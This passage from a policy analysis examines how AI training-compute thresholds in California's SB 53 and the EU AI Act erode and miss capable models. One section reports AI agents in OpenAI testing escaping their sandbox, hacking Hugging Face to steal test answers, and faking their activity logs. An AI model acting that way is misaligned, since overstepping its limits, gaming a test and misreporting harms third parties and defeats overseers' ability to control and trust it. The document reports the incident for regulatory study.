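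| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months | $2.6 million |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months | $320,000 |
| 20× | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months | $9,000 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months | $320 |

At their rated speed, 10,000 of the A100 chips described earlier would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after three years the same chips would need two weeks to reach the capability that once took 10^26 operations. If it fell sixfold a year, 1,000 chips would need 17 days, and if it fell sixtyfold a year, a single chip would need 17 days.

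The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold has also eroded since the AI Act became law in mid-2024. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that required 10^25 FLOP then takes about 1.5 × 10^23 at the end of 2026. That is barely above the 10^23 FLOP the Commission uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

Policymakers sometimes set a threshold above the training compute of every existing model. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, about five times the training compute of GPT-4. A fivefold margin lasts about 18 months if the training compute of the largest models grows threefold a year, and 11 months if it grows sixfold.

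Multiplying a run's compute by g^t gives its effective compute. If g is 6, a model trained today with 10^26 operations is as capable as one trained with about 2 × 10^28 operations would have been using the methods of three years ago.

### Gains that only large runs get

All of this assumes that g is the same for a run of 10^26 and a run of 10^20. Ho and colleagues say they assume this because they didn't have enough data to test it, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

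Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help large training runs much more than small ones. The main experimental evidence is a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at a series of compute budgets. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

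Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from the old design to modern Transformers is more than 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. Most of it comes from the Transformer itself and from the better split between parameters and data that Hoffmann's group found with Chinchilla. The other changes that Gundlach's group examined contributed little.

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as the fast estimates suggest, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs aren't that different. A few old inventions might help more as training compute grows, in which case part of the measured progress is just the effect of larger runs.

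The evidence is thin, though. Gundlach's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 10^23 result is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out post-training, and the estimate of gains from better data came from earlier studies.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how the effect enters a company's own measurements. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model. The 2026 methods appear to be a little over three times as efficient. But if the company runs them at the 2025 budget, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

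Davidson asks whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware, and he concludes that the distortion is probably small because companies likely measure progress every few months. His two budgets differ by only a factor of three. Estimating what a small actor can do requires extrapolating a frontier rate to budgets at least a thousand times smaller, where the distortion could be large. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a technique that makes a 10^25 run four times more efficient improves a 10^20 run by only 10 percent.

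The bottom row of the table is the least reliable because it applies the fastest published rate at a scale where many of the gains may not exist. The claim that one chip could soon reproduce a 10^26 FLOP model depends on that extrapolation. The threefold and sixfold rows are more reliable, since developers have trained many models at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP.

Better data weakens this reassurance. Epoch AI's review notes that capabilities improved in the year before its publication without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale-dependence can. A small developer may be able to buy, generate or copy good data, but nobody has measured how much that helps at small scale.

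### The speed-up since late 2025

Every estimate so far uses data from 2025 or earlier, and progress seems to have sped up since then. The best evidence of the speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

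METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, the speed-up is 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

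With models from all developers included, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to sustain.

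Another reason for some caution is that when Ho and colleagues tested a method for spotting accelerations in this kind of index, it raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulated cases with no acceleration. METR had a year of data and a good deal of other evidence, so its finding is stronger than that test suggests.

It would also be the second acceleration in a short time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the new doubling in pace would come on top of that earlier acceleration.

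The index tracks the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the speed at which it rises squares the yearly growth factor of effective compute. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to effective compute growing about 26-fold a year. Algorithms and data contributed a factor of six, and larger training runs contributed the rest, about 4.5. At twice that speed, effective compute would grow nearly 700-fold a year. If training runs still grew 4.5-fold a year, algorithms and data would have to supply a factor of about 150.

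Cotra (2026) makes the same point in terms of speed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, saying that algorithmic gains have to come perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The 150-fold figure is too uncertain to write into a rule. It depends on a value of k from older Meta models, and if reinforcement learning turns compute into capability more efficiently than pretraining did, the true factor is smaller. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 20-fold, which is still well above six. For the leading developers, sixfold now looks like a low estimate, which fits Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

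### What is causing it

METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

That leaves out the compute that researchers spend on experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI causes less than half of the speed-up once this compute is counted. The paper uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times more productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to buy K times as much compute. If it does, progress rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, with 55 percent of the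 credit going to AI and 45 percent to compute. Applied to METR's 80 percent, this split attributes about 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to R&D compute.

This assumes that the company could get the extra chips at a reasonable price and move them to research without leaving its products short of compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes serving customers and training models, so it doesn't show how much went to experiments.

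If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI set off the whole chain, and METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's 44 percent could both be right, depending on what "credit" means. The dispute doesn't affect the erosion formula, because the threshold goes out of date at the same speed either way. It matters more for forecasting, because chip supply limits how far R&D compute can grow, while gains from AI could build on themselves as the models improve. Cotra expects some drag even then, since each improvement takes more work to find than the last. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

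### Which rate to use

A threefold rate is fair for judging a past decision, such as the 2023 executive order, because it reflects the evidence from that period, but it is too slow for planning.

For a threshold that triggers duties on large developers, the frontier rate applies. Tenfold a year is a sensible planning figure, because it includes post-training and falls between the sixfold estimate and what METR's findings imply. At that rate, California's process, a yearly report followed by a bill that could take another year, would leave the threshold out of date by a factor of about 100 before it changed. The drafter should also check the effect of a sixtyfold rate, at which a threshold goes out of date by a factor of ten in about seven months.

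For a rule meant to keep a capability from small or hostile actors, the follower rate is the right one to use, starting from the date when a frontier model first shows the capability. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do something dangerous, and the rule doesn't monitor clusters that can perform 10^24 FLOP. Followers can reach the same capability on such a cluster in about 18 months if the compute they need falls 20-fold a year, and in a little over 13 months if it falls 60-fold. If the gap is much larger than a few hundredfold, scale-dependence makes the formula unreliable, and the regulator needs to test what small runs can do.

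A drafter arguing for or against a particular threshold should use the rate of progress least favorable to their position. Someone who wants to change the threshold has a solid case if it fails even at a threefold rate. Someone who wants to keep it until the next review should show that it survives a sixtyfold rate, or explain why progress that fast is unlikely for the developers the rule covers.

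## Checking a threshold against the models it was meant to catch

Erosion rates are averages, and the fastest published rate is 20 times the slowest. A regulator can also check whether the dangerous models that exist in a given year are above the threshold.

A threshold can fail in two directions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed number will miss powerful new models that took less compute, and will go on flagging older, inefficient ones. An audit needs a separate rate for each error:

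**miss rate = dangerous models below the line ÷ all dangerous models**

**needless-catch rate = harmless models above the line ÷ all models above the line**

Suppose developers release 60 models in a year, 20 of them above the compute threshold. Tests find a dangerous capability in 12 of those 20 and in 3 of the 40 below the threshold. The threshold misses 3 of the 15 dangerous models, a miss rate of 20 percent, and 8 of the 20 models it covers lack the capability, a needless-catch rate of 40 percent. A regulator who tests only the 20 covered models can calculate the needless-catch rate but not the miss rate, because every miss is among the 40 untested models.

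When a disclosure law's threshold misses a model, the main loss is information. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, but a company owes the state almost no evidence about a model below the threshold.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The clearest evidence that compute thresholds missed models in 2026 is Anthropic's statement that most of the year's Claude models, some of them at the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that many took considerably less and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

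Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, yet he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers need compute to test ideas, and the better methods they find let the final training run use less compute.

Anthropic did not give totals for individual models, so it is hard to judge how far below the threshold they fell. California could cover models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations by lowering its threshold slightly, but it would have to cut the threshold tenfold to cover models trained with 10^25. Anthropic also didn't publish its counting method, so the totals may or may not include the compute used to generate synthetic training text, or to train a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learned from.

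The figure does include post-training, as backslashN reported, but people still disagree about which models are below the 10^26 threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that Anthropic had referred only to "most" of the year's models. Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, could therefore have taken more than 10^26, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov thinks the models below the threshold are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. If he is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses the tier just below them.

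### How outside estimates went wrong

Nesov's estimates show why outsiders can't easily run this audit. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process each token, so the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token applies only to those active parameters. The table compares Nesov's guesses for the Opus 4 models before and after the disclosure. The last row applies the formula to his inputs.

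| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The revision cuts the estimate about fourfold, which moves these models from above California's threshold to below it. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so they don't confirm it. But each change is modest, and an outsider could easily have made either guess.

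An estimate of training compute based on hardware depends on the number format. A chip usually does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the same chips running for the same time could perform 10^26 16-bit operations or 2 × 10^26 8-bit operations. SB 53 counts both kinds of operation equally.

Estimates for the largest models have also come down. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* put Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. In December he used 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5.0, a model of the same class, and guessed that methods developed since then cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. By those figures, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold.

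### Why SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part and that they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them.

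OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. It let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigate for only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 incident reports, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The evidence suggests he meant the law's definition of a critical safety incident, not its compute threshold.

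No official has given compute as the reason. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts already put recent OpenAI models above 10^26. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. SB 1047 also used a 10^26 line, so if he is right, some other provision made the difference. Outsiders still can't completely rule out compute, because OpenAI doesn't usually publish how much training compute its models used.

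OpenAI's own explanation concerns a model's stage of development. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security controls and exposing its confidential information.

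Some duties do depend on whether a model has been released. A developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a model, so a model in internal testing has none. But SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The summaries are quarterly, though, and the company decides what to assess.

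The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines four categories of critical safety incident. The table applies each one to the hack.

| Category | What the law requires | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
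| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls | Must happen outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The state has a plausible case only under the deception category. The investigators found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception.

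The remaining requirement is that the deception "materially increased catastrophic risk". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this wording alongside the deadlines, which are normally 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute's list of ways a catastrophe could happen includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models evading their developer's control. One could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents attacking another company showed an increased risk of both. The state took a narrower view. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law doesn't aim to capture every hack in which an AI developer plays a part.

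The incident definition was the main obstacle to reporting the hack, and the stage of development was a lesser one. Lowering the compute threshold would not have made the hack reportable, and an audit of compute alone would have missed the problem.

The state has since turned to older laws. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations.

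### What California's review recommends

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September 2026. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the report's recommendations, which include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, broader incident reporting, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations address the two gaps that the Hugging Face hack exposed.

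The review also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, that would mean basic duties no longer depend on the compute threshold, although the headline recommendations don't include the 10^26 figure.

It would also reverse a decision from 2025. According to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opposition by narrowing SB 53 to exclude models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. The final law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need new legislation. The legislature therefore foresaw that the threshold could miss some risky models, but its finding doesn't cover frontier models from a leading company.

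For now these are only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Models above the line that may not need to be there

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed the main thresholds by the end of 2028. They project the total compute available for AI, estimate how much of it goes to training, and divide that among models of different sizes based on past patterns. They give the result as a range because each input is uncertain.

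Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It projects spending on that run, chip performance per dollar and the run's length, then samples other models from the historical distribution of sizes below it. The central scenario assumes that the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
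|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

The two forecasts roughly agree. A smooth curve through Epoch AI's central estimates gives about 120 models at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's central estimate but within their range.

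Both forecasts depend on public estimates of training compute, and the estimates for Anthropic's models were typically too high. If the same is true of other developers, fewer models will cross these thresholds than expected. The thresholds would then catch fewer models needlessly, but they would miss more of the models they were meant to catch if those models are just as capable as before.

Legal counts can also differ from these forecasts because they may define models differently or include different ones. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by post-training V3, but a regulator might count them separately. Epoch AI also includes only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones. When it made the forecast, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable. The farther a threshold falls behind the frontier,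 the more models a forecast like this will leave out.

A regulator has to decide whether danger means being near the frontier or having a particular ability before it can count a threshold's needless catches. The EU's test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones. In Epoch AI's central scenario, developers release 162 notable models in 2030, and only 11 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so many of the models above 10^25 FLOP would be needless catches under that test. But because methods keep improving, a 2028 model trained with 10^25 FLOP will probably be much more capable than GPT-4, which took about twice as much compute. If the worry is that someone could use such a model to build a weapon, the existence of stronger models doesn't make it safer.

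A regulator can also tolerate catching more models needlessly when the law imposes light duties, as California's does on small developers, than when each model caught needs a full risk assessment, as in the EU.

### Running the audit every year

California could attach such an audit to the Department of Technology's yearly report on SB 53's definitions, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* schedules with no end date. The department can only advise the Legislature, a weakness that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes. But nothing stops it from basing its advice on a count of errors. A yearly audit could work like this:

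1. Before looking at any models, write down the dangerous abilities the rule is meant to catch and the test score that counts as dangerous. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk supplies a starting list, including expert-level help with biological weapons and cyberattacks without human oversight. Keep some of the same tests each year so that results are comparable.
2. List the year's models on both sides of the line, including models that companies use only internally.
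3. Get each model's training compute from its developer, with separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any earlier model it builds on.
4. Test the models and calculate both error rates.
5. Review the year's serious incidents, whether or not anyone had to report them, and record which term of the law excluded each unreported one.

The regulator doesn't have the resources to test every model below the threshold, and a random sample is likely to miss dangerous models when they are rare. If 3 of 200 models below the threshold are dangerous, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 60 percent of the time. It's better to rank all 200 on a general capability score and test the top 30, plus any specialized model whose training data suggests a dangerous skill.

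Reliable compute data is harder to get. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their totals, and public estimates can be wrong by a factor of four. If errors of that size are common, outsiders can't tell which side of California's line a model is on when its estimated compute is between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26. Subpoenas may not solve the problem either. In the OpenAI lawsuit, the attorney general alleges that the company answered them with little more than public information and redacted documents.

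Two California laws signed in 2026 could help with testing, though neither provides compute totals. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

The European Commission can check its threshold more easily because its procedures record some of the errors. They confirm a needless catch when a provider persuades the Commission that a model above 10^25 poses no systemic risk, and a miss when the Commission designates a model below 10^25. But these records will understate the misses, since the Commission can only designate models it knows about.

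California's Department of Technology could start with a smaller request by asking each large AI company, whether or not SB 53 covers it, which of that year's models took more than 10^26 operations to train and how it counted the operations. Companies could refuse, but a yes or no for each model would reveal little about how they trained it.

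## Finding the compute that the legal count leaves out

A company can't say which of its models took more than 10^26 operations until it decides which operations to count. Developers now spend compute on several stages besides pretraining, often by running models other than the one they release. Someone drafting a rule needs to know how much capability each stage adds and whether the legal count includes its compute.

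### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

To teach a model to reason, a developer gives it problems with checkable answers and has it write many attempts at each one. Training then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. The EU and the three state laws all count the computing operations used in this process, but early on a small number of them produced large gains in capability.

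The first well-known case was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably started from. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Some of that gain came from o1 writing longer answers. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If that is right, the two models' totals were so close that almost any threshold would have put both on the same side.

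The starting point is known for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10 percent on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics contest, when reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 training steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

Developers shifted their budgets toward reasoning training, which offered gains comparable to those from more pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The research firm SemiAnalysis says OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement.

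The small shares in these examples are out of date. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training takes a tenth as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase would make them equal.

### The split in 2026

The leading labs don't publish how they divide their training compute. The best figures for 2026 come from smaller developers that start from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

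Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and added more pretraining on code and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training used about 85 percent of the total compute. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* traces the figure to a graphic Cursor published at launch. Digital Applied reports that post-training the earlier Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model.

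The 85 percent figure allows a rough estimate of Composer 2.5's total training compute. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* describes an earlier model in the same family as Kimi K2.5, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens. The factor-of-six formula gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP for its pretraining. If Kimi K2.5 took about the same, and this makes up the remaining 15 percent of Composer 2.5's compute, the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. A rule that counted only the base model's pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would put Composer 2.5 at less than a third of the threshold.

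Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also mentions a much larger model that the company is training from scratch with ten times the total compute. On the same assumptions, that is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold.

The most complete breakdown is from Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on a model that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and news work. They started from the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and estimated their own compute with the EU's hardware method:

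**compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization**

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. The table groups the stages, and the chip-hours come from the reported numbers of chips and seconds.

| Stage | Operations | Share | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 2.5 × 10^23 | 54% | 36,300 | 41% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.4 × 10^21 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
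| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 × 10^23 | 39% | 44,100 | 50% |
| Judge models that score answers | 2.6 × 10^22 | 6% | 6,400 | 7% |
| Total | 4.6 × 10^23 | | 87,800 | |

Reinforcement learning and its judges account for 45 percent of the operations but 57 percent of the chip time. The chips ran at an estimated 85 percent of peak speed in continued pretraining but only 35 to 56 percent in reinforcement learning, partly because of the time spent computing rewards. Reinforcement learning is therefore a smaller share of the FLOP count than of the cost of renting the chips.

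The utilization figures are uncertain. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. With the midpoints of those ranges, Thomson's chips and hours give about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the reported total. Thomson is far below 10^25 either way, but for a model near that threshold, the assumed utilization could decide which side it is on.

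Neither company is typical of the frontier, because both got their pretraining from someone else at little cost and so put a larger share of their own spending into later stages. Still, post-training can no longer be treated as negligible.

### Why adding the stages misleads

Legal counts weight every operation equally. But reinforcement learning and pretraining do different things for a model, and the value of an operation in one stage depends on how much compute the developer has already used in both.

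Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess because the experiment would have been far too expensive with full-size language models. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles, where a program can check every move. Across four of the model sizes, they tried a total of 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

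Within the range they tested, the score after reinforcement learning fits this formula:

**score = reference score + B × log10(RL compute ÷ reference RL compute)**

B is the gain from each tenfold increase in the compute spent on reinforcement learning (RL). Going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP adds as much as going from 10^24 to 10^25, with a hundredth of the compute. B also grows with the amount of pretraining, so the same amount of RL improves a better base model more. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss also led to better RL results at Cursor.

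Suppose two developers each use 10^25 FLOP, so their legal totals are identical. The first uses 9.9 × 10^24 for pretraining and 10^23 for reinforcement learning, and the second uses 8 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24. By the 2020 scaling law, the second model's pretraining loss is only about 1 percent higher. But it gets 20 times as much reinforcement learning, which is worth 1.3 × B, or somewhat less because its base is slightly weaker.

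Giving reinforcement learning a larger fixed weight would not solve this for long, because the return on each extra operation keeps falling. The best split also changes as a developer's total budget grows. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent. Across all the model sizes, it rose from about 20 to 28 percent.

The philosopher Toby Ord is much more pessimistic about the returns to reinforcement learning. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he describes how labs turned to it after the gains from larger pretraining runs slowed, and estimates that it takes roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match what 100 times more inference compute provides. Epoch AI objects that his data are thin. If Ord is even roughly right, a weight based on o1 would greatly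 overstate what reinforcement learning adds today.

The stages also improve different abilities. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning consistently raised the chance that a model's first answer was right. It had much less effect on the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right, which extra pretraining often raised more in the larger models. This matters for misuse because someone who can check answers and try again, as a hacker often can, gains less from reinforcement learning than someone who needs the first answer to work.

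Another approach is to limit each stage separately. One treaty proposal, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists under Scher's name, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP in total and post-training above 10^23. Thomson's reinforcement learning alone would exceed the post-training limit. Separate limits need no exchange rate between stages, but regulators would have to define where pretraining ends, and continued pretraining on a finished model could count as either pretraining or post-training.

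### Teachers, generated text and judges

Modern training relies heavily on other models. The compute used to train and run them often falls outside the count because the developer ran them separately or another company trained them.

Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Meta, for example, distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Distillation takes compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce the outputs, and to train the student. Epoch AI says current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

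Some distillation has no separate teacher. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake during training, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point in the text. The model with the hint then served as the teacher for the same model without it. The only extra compute was for running the model a second time, so a rule that treated all distillation as a loophole would also catch this harmless technique.

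With synthetic data, the quality of the model that wrote the text also matters. Generating text with OpenAI's GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Even the EU's count, which includes the operations spent generating such text, doesn't reflect the quality of the model that generated it. A page from a strong model may teach more than a page from a weak one that took just as much compute to write.

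Developers also generate whole training environments, which are simulated workspaces with tasks, tools and a way to score the result. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one type, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the company didn't disclose which model generated the tasks. Without that, nobody outside Cursor can work out how much compute it took to generate them or how capable that model was.

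Reinforcement learning also needs something to score the answers. When no program can check them, developers use another AI model, called a reward model or a judge, to score each one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited a strong "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Researchers' own accounting shows how easily this compute disappears:

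- *RSIMed* (2026) describes a medical AI system that trains on tasks it generates itself. The models that write the tasks and judge the answers take about a quarter of the estimated compute. They run on a separate server that doesn't log their tokens, so the researchers assumed 10,000 tokens per accepted task and 1,600 per judged answer. Their GPU-hour figure leaves that server out.
- *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) compares training methods at equal FLOP budgets. The budgets exclude reward computation, including the running of code that a model has written.
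- Chen and colleagues did include Thomson's judges, as a separate block of 32 chips that ran throughout reinforcement learning.

The Thomson example shows that a developer can count this compute without much trouble if it keeps records. A law could list reward scoring and task generation among the operations that count and require developers to log them.

### The full bill for one student model

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in a single model. The numbers below are invented, but the sizes are realistic.

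A developer trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and uses another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. It then trains a student with 20 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 5 trillion of those tokens, using 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Finally, the developer runs reinforcement learning on the student, with the compute for judging answers in about the same proportion as Thomson's.

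| Compute | Student's own run | With generated text and judging | Full upstream bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student pretraining | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Student reinforcement learning | 8.0 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
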